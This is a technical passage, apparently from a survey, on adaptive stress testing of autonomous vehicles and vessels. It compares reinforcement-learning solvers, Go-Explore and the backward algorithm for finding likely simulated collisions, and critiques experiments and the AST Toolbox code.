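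The general network's better average is harder to attribute to missing difficult bins. It found five fewer collisions from the bin centres than the separate networks did, but those five would have to average about −675, a loss of more than 13 points at each of the 50 steps, to account for the whole difference. Its best score was also better, which missing difficult bins cannot explain. But its result of 32 collisions comes from an easier test, since the other solvers could not choose their starting point within a bin.

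Missing seven of the centres is a weakness if engineers want to know whether a particular situation can end in a collision. Training raises the average reward over random starts, and a policy can achieve a good average while failing in some parts of the space of starting conditions. The search also treats all starting conditions as equally likely. A collision with a fast car and a slow pedestrian may score best only because the score ignores how rarely that combination occurs.

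Koren and Kochenderfer report that the general network converged after about 100 updates, while the set of separate recurrent networks was still improving after 500. Each update used 500,000 simulation steps, so the general network needed about 50 million. The first TRPO solver had needed 0.8 to 1 million calls for a single start. At that rate, training it once for each of 32 bins would take 26 to 32 million. This comparison is rough because the scenes differ, but it suggests that whether the general network needs fewer steps depends on how finely engineers divide the starting conditions. With three divisions per range instead of two, there would be 243 bins, and the general network would have a clear advantage.

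### Reliable failures and likely failures

A policy-gradient solver maximises the average reward over all the runs its policy might produce, whereas AST needs only one very good run. With an end penalty of 10,000, a policy that misses the failure once in 100 runs loses an average of at least 100 points per run, which is more than the entire likelihood penalty for TRPO's collision in the first crosswalk scene. Training therefore strongly favours larger disturbances than necessary, so that the failure still happens when the random part of the policy varies. The policy can move back towards milder disturbances as its spread shrinks, but only if training continues long enough.

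This problem appears in a test of a commercial trucking system. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) added errors to the truck's estimate of a nearby vehicle's position as that vehicle cut into the truck's lane. Their solver was soft actor-critic, a relative of policy-gradient methods. It trains a network to predict $Q$ and shifts the policy towards disturbances with high predicted $Q$, with an added entropy bonus. It also stores old steps and learns from them repeatedly, while TRPO and PPO discard each batch after using it. The end penalty included the closest approach during the run.

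They compared it with random sampling and diffusion-based failure sampling. The diffusion method trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs found so far, samples new runs from that model, and repeats.

| Method | Test runs | Collision rate | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | none |
| Soft actor-critic, after 1,000 training runs | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
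| Diffusion-based sampling, after 1,000 training runs | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Soft actor-critic was far better at producing collisions, with a computing cost of about 2 cents per collision, compared with 52 cents for the diffusion method. But it did worse by AST's own criterion, because its collisions were on average much less probable than those of the diffusion method. Nearly all of them also followed one pattern. Random sampling produced no collisions, which is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 1 in 670.

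Warner and colleagues also varied the end penalty, training each setting for 300 runs:

| End penalty | Collision rate | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45% | −2,465 |
| 1,000 | 72% | −2,124 |
| 5,000 | 55% | −3,951 |
| 10,000 | 96% | −5,360 |

The pattern is uneven, but the larger penalties generally gave more frequent and less probable collisions. If the penalty is too small, a near miss can score higher than a collision. Ordinary runs in this simulator have log-probabilities of roughly −1,500. With a penalty of 500 and the distance weight of 1,000 used here, an ordinary run that misses by 40 centimetres scores about −2,400, slightly better than the average collision at that setting. One remedy would be to start with a large penalty and lower it once most runs fail, while keeping it high enough that failures still score higher than near misses.

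The learning rate mattered even more. Rates of 0.0001 and 0.0003 produced collisions in 96 percent of the runs, while 0.00005 and 0.001 produced them in only 3 percent. An engineer who tried only 0.00005 or 0.001 could easily conclude that the truck was very hard to crash.

The collisions also contained unnecessary errors. The crash required a leftward error in the perceived position, but the policy first added errors to the right. Warner and colleagues attribute this to the solver's objective of maximising log-probability and reward. But their noise model is centred on zero, so an unnecessary error lowers the log-probability, and unfinished training seems a more likely explanation. With too little training, neural-network policies can leave unnecessary noise in a run, as tree search does.

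### How much memory and state information help

Sitorus and colleagues compared recurrent PPO, ordinary PPO and soft actor-critic on their ship simulator, with a discount factor of one. The solver directs two other ships to try to cause a collision with the ship under test. It chooses a new waypoint whenever one of these two ships reaches its current one, with at most five waypoints per ship, so a run has no more than ten decisions. This makes exploration much easier than it would be with hundreds of steering commands, and prevents the erratic steering that such commands can produce.

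They trained each solver five times, with 10 million decisions per training, and tested it on 100 traffic situations.

| Solver | Average collision rate | Range over five trainings | Average training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO | 66.8% | 64–69% | 5.4 days |
| PPO | 65.2% | 58–71% | 6.0 days |
| Soft actor-critic | 51.8% | 43–57% | 7.1 days |

Sitorus and colleagues credit the recurrent network with handling the hidden state better. But the 1.6-point difference from ordinary PPO is smaller than its standard error of about 2.4 points, so this experiment gives little evidence that memory raised the collision rate. Both versions of PPO clearly did better than soft actor-critic, which made 40 times as many network updates. However, in the example runs for one situation, where the ship under test was much faster than the others, only soft actor-critic found a collision. It did so by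 having a ship take a wide approach and then turn sharply.

The reward also gave the solvers a lot of guidance. It included a bonus for choosing a course that would intercept the ship under test, and it penalised large changes of course instead of using the log-probability of each disturbance. The results therefore show how well the solvers learn from a detailed reward, not a sparse one. The solvers were trained and tested on the same 100 situations, so the collision rates don't measure performance in new traffic.

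In an experiment on an autonomous passenger ferry, access to the simulator's state made only a small difference. Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel, in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, ran 50,000 simulations with a solver that received the positions and headings of all vessels and chose the disturbances directly. It caused 4,493 collisions. A solver that received no state and chose only random seeds caused 4,035. At first, in most collisions, another vessel rammed the ferry while it stood still, so the researchers redefined failure to require that the ferry be moving. The paper also describes earlier work by Lipkis and co-workers, who used PPO to test a version of ACAS X for small drones and found failures that helped its developers refine it.

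### Reusing a policy

A trained policy can respond to a new situation, unlike the list of seeds from a tree search. Warner and colleagues changed the distance at which the vehicle cut in by 5 metres in either direction and ran their policy 100 times in each case, and every run ended in a collision. Such tests help check whether a weakness extends beyond one exact scene, although a policy that uses excessively large disturbances will also transfer easily.

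A change to the system under test can be much harder for a trained policy to handle. When Sitorus and colleagues altered their collision avoidance system to turn to port instead of starboard, the collision rate of a trained policy fell from 68 to 19 percent. The policy had learned to exploit starboard turns, so the drop does not show that the altered system was safer. After another 10 million decisions of training with both versions, the rate on the altered system rose to 55 percent. Engineers who test a software update with an old policy therefore need to retrain the policy before they interpret a lower failure rate as an improvement.

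A single policy also tends to repeat one kind of failure. *Adversarial Stress Test for Autonomous Vehicle via Series Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training policies in a series. The method uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and dynamic time warping, which compares two paths even when they unfold at different speeds.

### Separating whether a failure is possible from its cost

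The value network in an AST solver has to predict both whether a run will fail and how much its disturbances will reduce the reward. With an end penalty of 100,000, an error of 0.1 percent in predicting the penalty is 100 points, about as much as the disturbances reduce the reward in total for the best collisions in the recurrent experiments. Training usually minimises squared errors, so it mainly reduces errors in predicting the penalty, and the network may predict the effect of disturbances poorly.

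*LEAP-CBF* (2026) separates the two questions in a closely related problem. It alternates between training an adversary to push a system into failure with the least total disturbance effort, while a fixed safety controller tries to prevent it, and training the controller against that adversary. A network estimates the smallest effort needed to cause a failure from each state. One classifier identifies states from which the system fails without any disturbance, where the effort is zero. Another identifies states from which the adversary cannot reach a failure, where the effort is infinite. An AST solver could use the same division to keep the end penalty out of its cost predictions. The second classifier would still need examples of both outcomes, but until the solver finds its first failure, it only has examples without one.

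## Go-Explore: return to a saved point, then explore

A policy-gradient solver changes its policy after every batch, so it can stop producing a promising beginning before it has explored what follows. Tree search stores only the first few steps of a run. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, with one way of reaching each, and starts every new run from an entry in that archive.

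### Detachment and derailment

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) designed Go-Explore for Atari games with very rare rewards. They argued that the usual approach at the time, giving the learner a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, has two faults, which they named detachment and derailment.

Detachment means losing track of a promising place. Suppose a game starts between two mazes. The learner explores half of the west maze, collecting bonuses as it goes, then wanders into the east maze and explores all of it. The bonuses on the way to the unexplored half of the west maze are now used up, and the neural network can probably no longer reproduce the route, so the learner may never go back.

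Derailment means failing to return to a place the learner still remembers. Most algorithms explore by adding random actions to the current policy, even on the way back to such a place. If a route needs 100 exact actions and each has a 5 percent chance of being replaced by a random one, the learner completes the route about once in 170 attempts.

### The archive

Go-Explore groups similar situations into cells. The archive starts with one cell, the beginning of the game, and the algorithm repeats four steps:

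1. Choose a cell from the archive at random, with higher odds for cells that look promising.
2. Return to it exactly, without any random actions.
3. Explore from there. In the Atari experiments, this meant 100 random actions, with a 95 percent chance at each step of repeating the previous one.
4. Add every new cell to the archive. If the run reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, replace the stored route.

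In the version that uses no knowledge of the game, Ecoffet and colleagues shrank each screen to a greyscale picture of 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of brightness. Two moments in the game belong to the same cell if their shrunken pictures match.

A longer version of the earlier eight-step example shows why grouping helps. Suppose a failure needs twenty unusual disturbances in a row, and the solver tosses a fair coin at each step. About one complete run in a million then succeeds. Now let each cell hold all beginnings with the same number of steps and the same number of unusual disturbances. There are only 210 such cells before the last step. A solver that picks cells at random gives rare situations the same chance of selection as common ones, so on average it picks the longest unbroken streak at least once in 210 runs, and it extends that streak half the time. It therefore needs at most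 8,400 runs on average to reach the failure.

Returning to a cell by replaying the actions that led to it can take a lot of computation. Ecoffet and colleagues avoided replay by saving the game emulator's state in each cell and restoring it. They estimate that with replay, one version of the algorithm would have needed 1.5 billion frames instead of 58 million to finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and 151 billion instead of 582 million to finish the eleventh. Replay adds much less computation in AST because the replayed beginning is part of a run of ordinary length, as in tree search.

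### Results in games and later versions

In Montezuma's Revenge, the exploration stage solved the first level in 57 of 100 searches. After a second stage trained a network on the routes found, the average score was 43,763, compared with about 11,500 for the best earlier methods. In 51 of the 57 successful searches, the highest-scoring route exploited a little-known bug that lets the player stay in a treasure room and collect gems indefinitely. Ecoffet and colleagues say that finding such bugs makes the algorithm useful for debugging, and also suggest using it to search a simulator for diverse catastrophes.

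The same shrunken pictures worked poorly in Pitfall, a game with 32 rewards scattered over 255 rooms. The algorithm reached 22 rooms and found no reward, because the archive had merged places that look alike but call for different actions. With 16 levels of brightness instead of eight, the search reached up to 30 rooms and then ran out of memory. When the researchers defined cells by room number and position, the algorithm reached all 255 rooms.

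The later version, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) describe in *First return, then explore*, adjusts the size of the cells during the search. It tries different settings on a sample of recent frames and prefers those with a high value of

$$\frac{H}{\sqrt{|n/T-1|+1}},$$

where $n$ is the number of cells a setting produces, $T$ is a target number, and $H$ measures how evenly the frames are spread over the cells (one means perfectly evenly). In its exploration stage, this version found routes with better-than-human scores in all 55 Atari games tried.

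Go-Explore also solved a robotics task that resembles AST more closely, because the only reward comes at the end. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. A learner that received bonuses for reaching unfamiliar cells, using the same cells as Go-Explore, also found none, even though it trained for 50 times as long as Go-Explore explored. Go-Explore quickly found ways to reach all four shelves.

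Another variant uses a trained policy to return to a cell, so it does not need to restore or replay anything. The policy can also help with exploring. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, runs that explored with the policy eventually discovered over four times as many cells as runs that took random actions. *Quality-diversity in Dissimilarity Spaces* (2022) generalises Go-Explore to any problem with a measure of how different two candidates are, and is aimed at objectives that take a lot of computation to evaluate, such as simulations.

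### The version for stress testing

Koren and Kochenderfer adapted the exploration stage to AST in 2020. They wanted a solver that works without a distance reward and without access to the simulator's internal state. The second condition rules out the original cells, which depend on what the game looks like. They therefore index a cell by

$$\text{hash}\big([\,t,\ \tilde x_t\,]\big),$$

where $t$ is the step number, $\tilde x_t$ is the latest disturbance after rounding, and the hash turns the two into a single label. Two runs that apply nearly the same disturbance at step 30 reach the same cell, whatever happened in the first 29 steps. Each cell also stores the full list of disturbances that led to it, and the solver returns by replaying this list.

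After returning, the solver draws disturbances uniformly from the allowed range until the run ends. It does not use the 95 percent chance of repetition, which Ecoffet and colleagues included to keep exploration moving in a consistent direction. This omission matters at the crosswalk because independent accelerations largely cancel out, as explained in the section on rare failures. With the repetition rule, the pedestrian's speed would typically change about 5.6 times as much over 100 steps, with the same average likelihood penalty.

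Including the step number in the index also changes how the replacement rule works. All routes to a cell then have the same length, so only the score can make one better than another.

### How the solver chooses a cell

The odds of choosing a cell depend on three counts: how often the solver has started a run from it, how often it has done so since that last led to a new or improved cell, and how often any run has passed through it. For each count $n_a$, the cell receives

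$$w_a\left(\frac{1}{n_a+0.001}\right)^{0.5}+0.00001,$$

with weights $w_a$ of 0.1, 0 and 0.3. The zero switches off the second count. The total score is

$$\text{score}(c) = v_c\Big(1+\sum_a \text{count score}_a\Big),$$

where $v_c$ is an estimate of the cell's value. The solver divides each cell's score by the sum of all the scores to get its probability.

With these constants, the part in brackets comes to:

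| Cell | Part in brackets |
|---|---|
| Seen once, never chosen | 4.46 |
| Seen twice, chosen once | 1.31 |
| Seen 1,000 times, chosen 100 times | 1.02 |

If the values are equal, the solver is about 4.4 times as likely to choose the new cell as the much-visited one. Nearly all of this advantage disappears the first time the solver chooses the new cell. The formula gives 3.16 points for a count of zero, because it divides by the square root of 0.001, but only 0.10 for a count of one. The counts therefore mainly separate cells that have never been a starting point from all the others.

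The weights come from Ecoffet and colleagues, who tuned them on Montezuma's Revenge without game knowledge. The same tuning on Pitfall gave 1, 1 and 0, so the best weights depend on the problem. The best weights for the crosswalk could be quite different from both.

The value estimate is new in the AST version. In the game, the algorithm could favour cells on the highest level reached, but a stress test has no levels. Koren and Kochenderfer instead update

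$$v_c \leftarrow v_c+\frac{(r+\gamma v^*_{\text{child}})-v_c}{N},$$

where $r$ is the cell's reward, $N$ is the number of visits, $\gamma$ is the discount factor of 0.99 and $v^*_{\text{child}}$ is the highest value among the cells that directly follow this one. The update then passes back to the cell before, and so on to the start. Taking the highest value avoids the problem that averages cause in tree search.

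### Negative values in the released code

Every reward in AST is zero or negative, so the values are negative too, and the published formula then favors worse cells. Suppose two cells have the same counts and values of −10 and −400. Both scores are negative, and so is their sum, so dividing each score by the sum gives positive probabilities, but the cell with value −400 gets 40 times the probability of the better one.

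The AST Toolbox avoids this. It is an open-source Python package that, according to *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, includes tree search, deep reinforcement learning and Go-Explore. AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.algos.go_explore* replaces $v_c$ in the score with

$$\frac{1}{\max(|v_c|,\,1)},$$

and gives cells where a run has ended a weight of zero. A value of −10 now gives a weight of 0.1 and a value of −400 gives 0.0025, so the better cell is 40 times as likely. AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.envs.go_explore_ast_env* then draws a cell at random and accepts it with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score so far. If it rejects the cell, it draws another. After 10,000 rejections it takes any cell with a score above zero. This gives the right proportions without adding up the scores of the whole archive.

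A more serious problem is how the code calculates the values. When a run reaches a new cell, the code updates the previous cell with the new cell's value, which is still zero, and leaves out the new cell's reward. A cell's reward therefore counts only if another cell follows it. No cell follows the last one in a run, so the end penalty never reaches the earlier cells. The values contain only likelihood penalties, so the search cannot identify beginnings that have led to a failure.

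As a result, the code favours cells near the end of a run, because few costs remain after them. If every step costs 10 points, a cell one step before the end of a 50-step run has a value of −10, and a cell at the first step has a value of −389. The late cell is 39 times as likely to be a starting point. With equal counts, about half the starting points drawn from such a run lie in the last five steps before its end. This preference easily outweighs the counts:

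| Cell | Value | Score in the code |
|---|---|---|
| New, early in the run | −389 | 0.011 |
| Chosen 100 times, near the end | −10 | 0.102 |

The code would behave quite differently if it followed the published update and kept the reciprocal. Before the first failure, every cell's value would include the discounted end penalty of 100,000, so the values would range from about −61,000 at the start of a run to −100,000 near the end. The search would choose among cells almost evenly, slightly favoring early ones. Once a run failed with a total penalty of, say, 300 points, the cells leading to that failure would become 200 to 300 times as likely to be chosen as the rest, and the search would concentrate on improving that failure.

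The replacement rule in the code also differs from the paper's, comparing only the reward of the latest step instead of the scores for reaching the cell. Two routes to the same cell end in nearly the same disturbance, so their latest rewards are nearly equal, and the code may replace a likely history with a very unlikely one. A collision earns a reward of zero, which is higher than the reward for any ordinary step. If a run collides in a cell that other runs have passed through safely, the collision replaces the cell's saved point, and the solver can never start from that cell again.

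The code also restores saved simulator states instead of replaying disturbances. This is faster, but a tester whose compiled program cannot save its state would have to add replay. Koren and Kochenderfer may have run their experiments with a different version of the code, so these faults may not explain their results.

### What the index leaves out

Cells in the original Go-Explore group similar situations, but the AST cells group situations whose most recent disturbances are similar. A pedestrian who has sprinted into the road and one who has stood still on the kerb therefore share a cell if both do the same thing at step 30, and the archive keeps only one of the two situations.

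In the twenty-step example, this index can make the failure much harder to find. Each step has two cells, "ordinary" and "unusual", which makes 39 cells before the last step, counting the start. If each cell keeps its likeliest history, the "unusual" cell at step 10 holds nine ordinary disturbances followed by one unusual one, and that history can no longer lead to the failure. Only the start and the first "unusual" cell can still lead to it. A solver that picks all cells equally often would then find the failure one-thirteenth as often as one that tosses a coin at every step.

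Finer rounding makes such mergers less common, but the number of cells grows quickly. A crosswalk disturbance has six components. Dividing each into only five bins gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells per step, or 781,250 over 50 steps. The toolbox's default rounds each component towards zero to the nearest thousandth. If each component can range from −1 to 1, that makes about 2,000 bins per component and more than $10^{19}$ cells per step, so two different runs would practically never share a cell.

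When that happens, the archive is a list of every step the solver has simulated, and it loses the advantage that grouping gave in the twenty-step example. If the solver also ignores the cells' values when choosing where to start, both the stored beginning of each run and its continuation are series of uniformly random disturbances. The complete run is then no more likely to fail, on average, than one with uniformly random disturbances from start to finish. Go-Explore can do better than random sampling only if its cells group similar situations, if its value estimates favour cells that are more likely to lead to failures, or if restoring saved states reduces the computation per run.

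Koren and Kochenderfer do not give the width of their bins, so it's unclear how much grouping there was in their experiments. The automatic method from the later Atari version would not determine the width either, because uniformly random disturbances fill equal bins evenly at any width. Its formula would only bring the number of cells close to the target.

A better index may be possible without access to the simulator's internal state. The solver chooses the pedestrian's accelerations, so it can add them up to calculate the pedestrian's speed and position. Cells based on these numbers would separate the sprinter from the bystander. A tester would have to know what the disturbances mean, but would not need a measure of distance to failure. When the simulator's state is available, the toolbox can use it for the index.

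### Easy, medium and hard crosswalk scenes

Koren and Kochenderfer tested three versions of the crosswalk scene:

| Setting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance reward | yes | no | no |
| Pedestrian's start, from the lane's centre | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Horizon | 50 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
| Length of a step | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.05 s |

In the easy scene, where ordinary walking leads to a collision, the best possible score is zero. In the other two scenes, a collision requires unusual disturbances. If the pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second, as in the 2019 experiments, they need 4.3 of the run's five seconds to reach the lane's centre from 6 metres away. The published weight of the distance reward in the easy scene is 1,000 per metre in one place and 10,000 in another, but either is large enough to guide the search.

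They compared Go-Explore with tree search and with a recurrent network trained by PPO, and gave each solver 100 iterations with a batch size of 500. The first-stage results were:

| Scene | Go-Explore | Tree search | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | failure, the least likely of the three | failure | failure, the likeliest of the three |
| Medium | failure | likelier failure than Go-Explore's | no failure |
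| Hard | failure | no failure | no failure |

In the easy scene, all three solvers found a collision quickly. Go-Explore and tree search hardly improved on their first collision, while PPO kept improving through all 100 iterations but still ended some way from zero. The next section describes a second training stage that improved the failures from every solver.

The main evidence for Go-Explore comes from the hard scene. It may have succeeded there because it can start a run from any step. With the settings used for tree search, a tree whose runs spread evenly would be fewer than ten steps deep, leaving over 90 steps to chance. Go-Explore can keep the first 60 steps of a run and vary only the rest.

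The failures Go-Explore found in the hard scene were very unlikely. Koren and Kochenderfer plot them on a scale from about −1,500 to −500, where the score is minus the sum of the Mahalanobis distances. If all six disturbances are drawn from the probability model, the distance averages about 2.35 per step, so a full run of 100 steps scores about −235. Go-Explore draws its disturbances uniformly, which makes extreme values far more common than under the model. Like tree search, it cannot remove extreme values that contribute nothing to the collision.

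Go-Explore's scores in the hard and medium scenes are very similar once adjusted for the number of steps, and Koren and Kochenderfer conclude from this that it copes well with long horizons. But if most of the score comes from uniformly random disturbances, doubling the number of steps will about double the score, so the adjusted scores would be similar anyway. The stronger evidence is that Go-Explore found a collision at all.

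### How far the comparison can be trusted

The easy and medium scenes differ in two ways, so comparing them does not establish why PPO failed in the medium one. The medium scene has no distance reward, and the likelihood penalty leads PPO towards a collision only in the easy scene. PPO might therefore have succeeded in the easy scene even without the distance reward. Testing PPO from the 4-metre start without the distance reward and from the 6-metre start with it would separate the two causes.

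The PPO baseline also had settings that make exploration difficult. It had no entropy bonus to counteract the contraction described in the previous section. Its clipping range was 1.0, whereas Schulman and colleagues had obtained their best results with 0.2. A range of 1.0 sets the lower limit on the ratio of new to old probability at zero, which has no effect because the ratio can't be negative. Only a penalty on the KL divergence limited how quickly the policy could stop sampling unusual disturbances. The other two solvers drew disturbances uniformly throughout the search, so their sampling could not contract in this way.

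The amount of simulation is uncertain too, because Koren and Kochenderfer do not say whether the batch size counts runs or steps. If it counts runs, each solver had 50,000 runs, or up to 2.5 million steps in the medium scene, more than the 0.8 to 1 million steps TRPO had needed in the first crosswalk experiments. If it counts steps, PPO had about ten full runs per update and 50,000 steps in total, a tenth of what the general recurrent network had used for a single update. PPO's failure to find a collision would then be very weak evidence against the method. For Go-Explore with five bins per component, 50,000 steps could fill at most 6 percent of the cells, while 2.5 million steps would average about three visits per cell.

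All three solvers depend on random choices, and Koren and Kochenderfer report no repeated searches. If each solver had a 50% chance of finding a collision in the hard scene, Go-Explore would be the only one to succeed in one experiment out of eight. Running ten searches per solver, each with a different random seed, would show whether Go-Explore is more likely to find a collision than the other two.

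They also did not test uniform random sampling without an archive, the obvious baseline because Go-Explore itself explores by uniform random sampling. This baseline might find collisions in the medium scene at about the same rate as Go-Explore. If it also matched Go-Explore in the hard scene, the wide range of disturbances would explain the results, rather than the return to saved points.

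## The backward algorithm: training from the end of a known failure

The collisions that Go-Explore found in the hard crosswalk scene were very unlikely, probably because many of their disturbances did nothing to cause the crash. The backward algorithm takes a failure like this and trains a policy on it, working from the end towards the start. Salimans and Chen developed it for Montezuma's Revenge in 2018. Two years later, Koren and Kochenderfer used it in AST as a second training stage.

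### How the starting point moves back

The algorithm needs one recorded run that succeeds, called the demonstration. Salimans and Chen use it as follows:

1. Put a reset point $\tau$ at the end of the demonstration.
2. Start each training run from a step $\tau^*$ at or just before the reset point. From there on, the policy chooses every action.
3. Update the policy with PPO after each batch of runs.
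4. When at least 20 percent of the runs do as well as the demonstration, move $\tau$ back a little and continue.
5. Stop when $\tau$ reaches the beginning.

A run does as well as the demonstration if

$$\sum_{t\ge\tau^*} r_t \;\ge\; \sum_{t\ge\tau^*}\tilde r_t,$$

where $\tilde r_t$ is the reward that the demonstration earned at step $t$. In the game, the policy first starts right in front of the key and needs only one jump. Later it starts halfway up the ladder, then in front of the skull, and so on back to the entrance.

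Salimans and Chen found that their demonstration helped only when they moved the starting point back gradually. Hosu and Rebedea had earlier restarted Atari games from recorded states without moving the starting point back. Salimans and Chen also tried moving it on a schedule fixed in advance, but this did not work well on hard games.

Salimans and Chen recorded the demonstration themselves, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes, and scored 71,500. After two weeks of training on 128 graphics processors, the policy scored 74,500. It collected extra diamonds and used a key that neither of them had known reappears after a while. But they also reported that some training runs never converged, and they found no settings that worked for the whole of Gravitar or Pitfall.

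In November 2018, *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018) reported results that needed no human demonstration. Go-Explore's first stage finds routes, and its second stage applies the backward algorithm to them.

### The eight-step example in reverse

In the eight-step example, the system fails only after eight unusual disturbances in a row, each with a probability of 0.1. If a run copies the first seven from a demonstration and chooses only the last one at random, the system fails once in 10 runs on average. If the policy learns from that one failure, a run that copies only the first six also has just one new disturbance to find, which takes about another 10 runs. All eight stages take about 80 runs, compared with 100 million for random sampling from the start.

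The July 2018 announcement says that learning time grows linearly with the number of actions $N$, while the December paper says quadratically. Both are right for this example if the announcement counts runs and the paper counts simulated steps. The backward algorithm needs $10N$ runs, but runs get longer in later stages, so the total is $5N(N+1)$ steps, or 360 for eight disturbances.

The calculation assumes that the policy always repeats the disturbances it has learned. If it repeats each one only 90 percent of the time, the eight stages take about 119 runs, which is still very few. A chain of 50 disturbances would take 500 runs with perfect reliability, about 650 at 99 percent, and about 17,000 at 90 percent.

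It also assumes that the solver can return the simulator to any point on the demonstration. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an earlier robotics paper, makes the same assumption but needs only one example of the goal, not a whole demonstration. It finds starting points by taking random actions from the goal, so the robot must be able to get from the goal back to those starting points. This suits car crashes poorly, because no ordinary driving leads from a collision back to the moments before it.

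An AST solver can return to a point by replay. It can also use saved states, as AST Toolbox's *ast_toolbox.envs package* does, but the tester has to write the functions that save and restore them. The template in AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.simulators.ast_simulator* leaves both functions empty. Other required functions in the template raise an error until the tester writes them, but these two don't, so a tester who forgets them may get no warning.

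The figure of 80 runs doesn't include the work of obtaining the demonstration. Salimans and Chen could get one by playing the game themselves, but an AST solver that has to find its first failure by random sampling still needs the 100 million runs.

### Making a known failure more likely

AST papers and code call the demonstration an expert trajectory, but the expert is usually an earlier solver. Tree search, PPO or Go-Explore finds a failure, and the backward algorithm then tries to find a more likely version of it. In the work of Du and Driggs-Campbell, the experts are people, who label dangerous moments but do not supply failing runs.

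Suppose a run has 20 steps and the system fails if the last eight disturbances are all unusual. A solver that picks an ordinary or unusual disturbance with equal probability at each step finds this failure about once in 256 runs. When it does, about six of the first twelve disturbances will also be unusual, although the failure doesn't require them. Replacing one of those six with an ordinary disturbance makes the run nine times as probable, and replacing all six makes it about 530,000 times as probable.

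The backward algorithm first trains on the last eight steps, where a single ordinary disturbance prevents the failure and incurs the end penalty. The policy learns to keep the disturbances in these steps unusual. Once the starting point moves into the first twelve steps, nearly every run fails and the runs differ only in their likelihood penalty, so the policy learns to choose ordinary disturbances in those steps. The likelihood penalty leads a policy-gradient solver away from failures when no run fails, but here it leads the solver to more likely failures.

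In AST, a run that starts partway through the demonstration also gives a complete result, because the solver can join the demonstration's disturbances up to that point to the new ones and replay the whole list. The best failure may therefore come from any stage of the training.

### A fixed number of epochs

Koren and Kochenderfer changed the rule for moving the starting point. They train for a fixed number of epochs at each starting point, where an epoch is one batch of runs followed by an update of the policy. This makes the amount of simulation predictable. It also suits the purpose better than the 20 percent rule, because a policy can match a noisy demonstration long before it finds the likeliest version of the failure. However, the starting point moves back even if the policy has not yet learned to fail from there.

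The released code works differently. In AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.algos.backward_algorithm*, the number of epochs per starting point is only an upper limit, ten by default. The starting point moves back as soon as one run in a batch scores at least as well as the demonstration. At the true start, one such run ends training.

Stopping there makes sense for a game. In AST, matching the demonstration is the minimum, and a very noisy demonstration is easy to match, so the code may spend only one batch on each starting point. A tester who wants a likelier failure can remove the early exit or run the algorithm again with the improved failure as the new demonstration.

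AST Toolbox also adds the demonstration's earlier steps to the start of each training run before it updates the policy, so the policy trains partly on disturbances it did not choose. Salimans and Chen do something similar to fill their network's memory, but they exclude the copied steps from the update. In AST Toolbox, all runs in a batch share the same copied steps, so the effect of those steps should largely cancel if the value network is accurate. Otherwise the policy may learn part of the noise that the second stage is meant to remove.

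### The second-stage results

Koren and Kochenderfer applied the second stage to every failure from their three crosswalk scenes, and all of them became more likely:

| Scene | Tree search | PPO | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | close to zero, the best possible score | close to zero | improved, but still less likely than PPO's first-stage failure |
| Medium | improved | no failure to improve | improved |
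| Hard | no failure to improve | no failure to improve | improved |

Only the easy scene has a known best score, so for the other two the results show that the failures became more likely, but not how far they remain from the most likely one. Koren's thesis, *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, says more cautiously that the algorithm "can often" improve failures found by any reinforcement learning method.

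Go-Explore's result in the easy scene suggests that the quality of the demonstration matters. Its first failure was the least likely of the three and remained so after the second stage. The training schedule may be partly responsible, because the policy practises the last step of the run from every starting point but chooses the first disturbance only in the final stage of training. A noisy beginning therefore gets the least training. With one search per solver, chance could also explain the difference.

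Each update in the second stage used a batch of 5,000, ten times the first stage's 500. These sizes are probably in simulation steps, since five epochs took 25,600 steps, or 5,120 each, in the 2021 experiments of Koren and colleagues. If so, each solver's first stage took 50,000 steps in total. With the toolbox's default limit of ten epochs per starting point, the second stage on a 50-step failure could take up to 2.5 million steps, 50 times as many. Koren and Kochenderfer may have used a different number of epochs, but even one per starting point would take 250,000 steps.

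This matters most for PPO in the easy scene, where it was still improving when the first stage ended. More training from the true start might have brought it just as close to zero without any demonstration. The evidence is better in the hard scene. PPO had found no failure there, so more training from the true start would probably have pushed it further towards ordinary behaviour, whereas the second stage had a failure to work from.

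A much simpler method might also have removed a lot of the noise. A tester could set one of the six numbers at one step to zero, rerun the simulation, and keep the change if the car still hits the pedestrian. Trying this once for every number in a 50-step simulation takes 300 reruns, or at most 15,000 steps, the same number as in three batches of the second stage. This would probably work well for sensor errors that play no part in the collision, and less well where several disturbances have to change together. Koren and Kochenderfer did not compare their method with a simple one like this.

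### Dependence on the demonstration

The backward algorithm tends to stay near the failure it starts from. Suppose the pedestrian in the demonstration sprints into the road, but there is a more likely collision in which the pedestrian walks normally and a sensor error hides them from the car. To reach the second collision, the policy has to drop the sprint and add the sensor error at the same time. If it makes only one of these changes, the car may not hit the pedestrian, and the run then receives the end penalty. Training from several different failures reduces this risk, but each needs its own search and second stage.

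A recorded failure may also no longer end in a crash after engineers update the system under test, in which case the backward algorithm has no failure to start from. Uesato and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents, which may learn to handle the exact situations in their training and still fail in others. A search that only repeats old failures may then find none.

Replaying the demonstration to reach each starting point roughly doubles the amount of simulation. With the same number of runs from each of 50 starting points, 49 percent of the simulated steps only repeat the demonstration. Restoring saved states avoids this where the simulator supports it.

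### Training on many demonstrations

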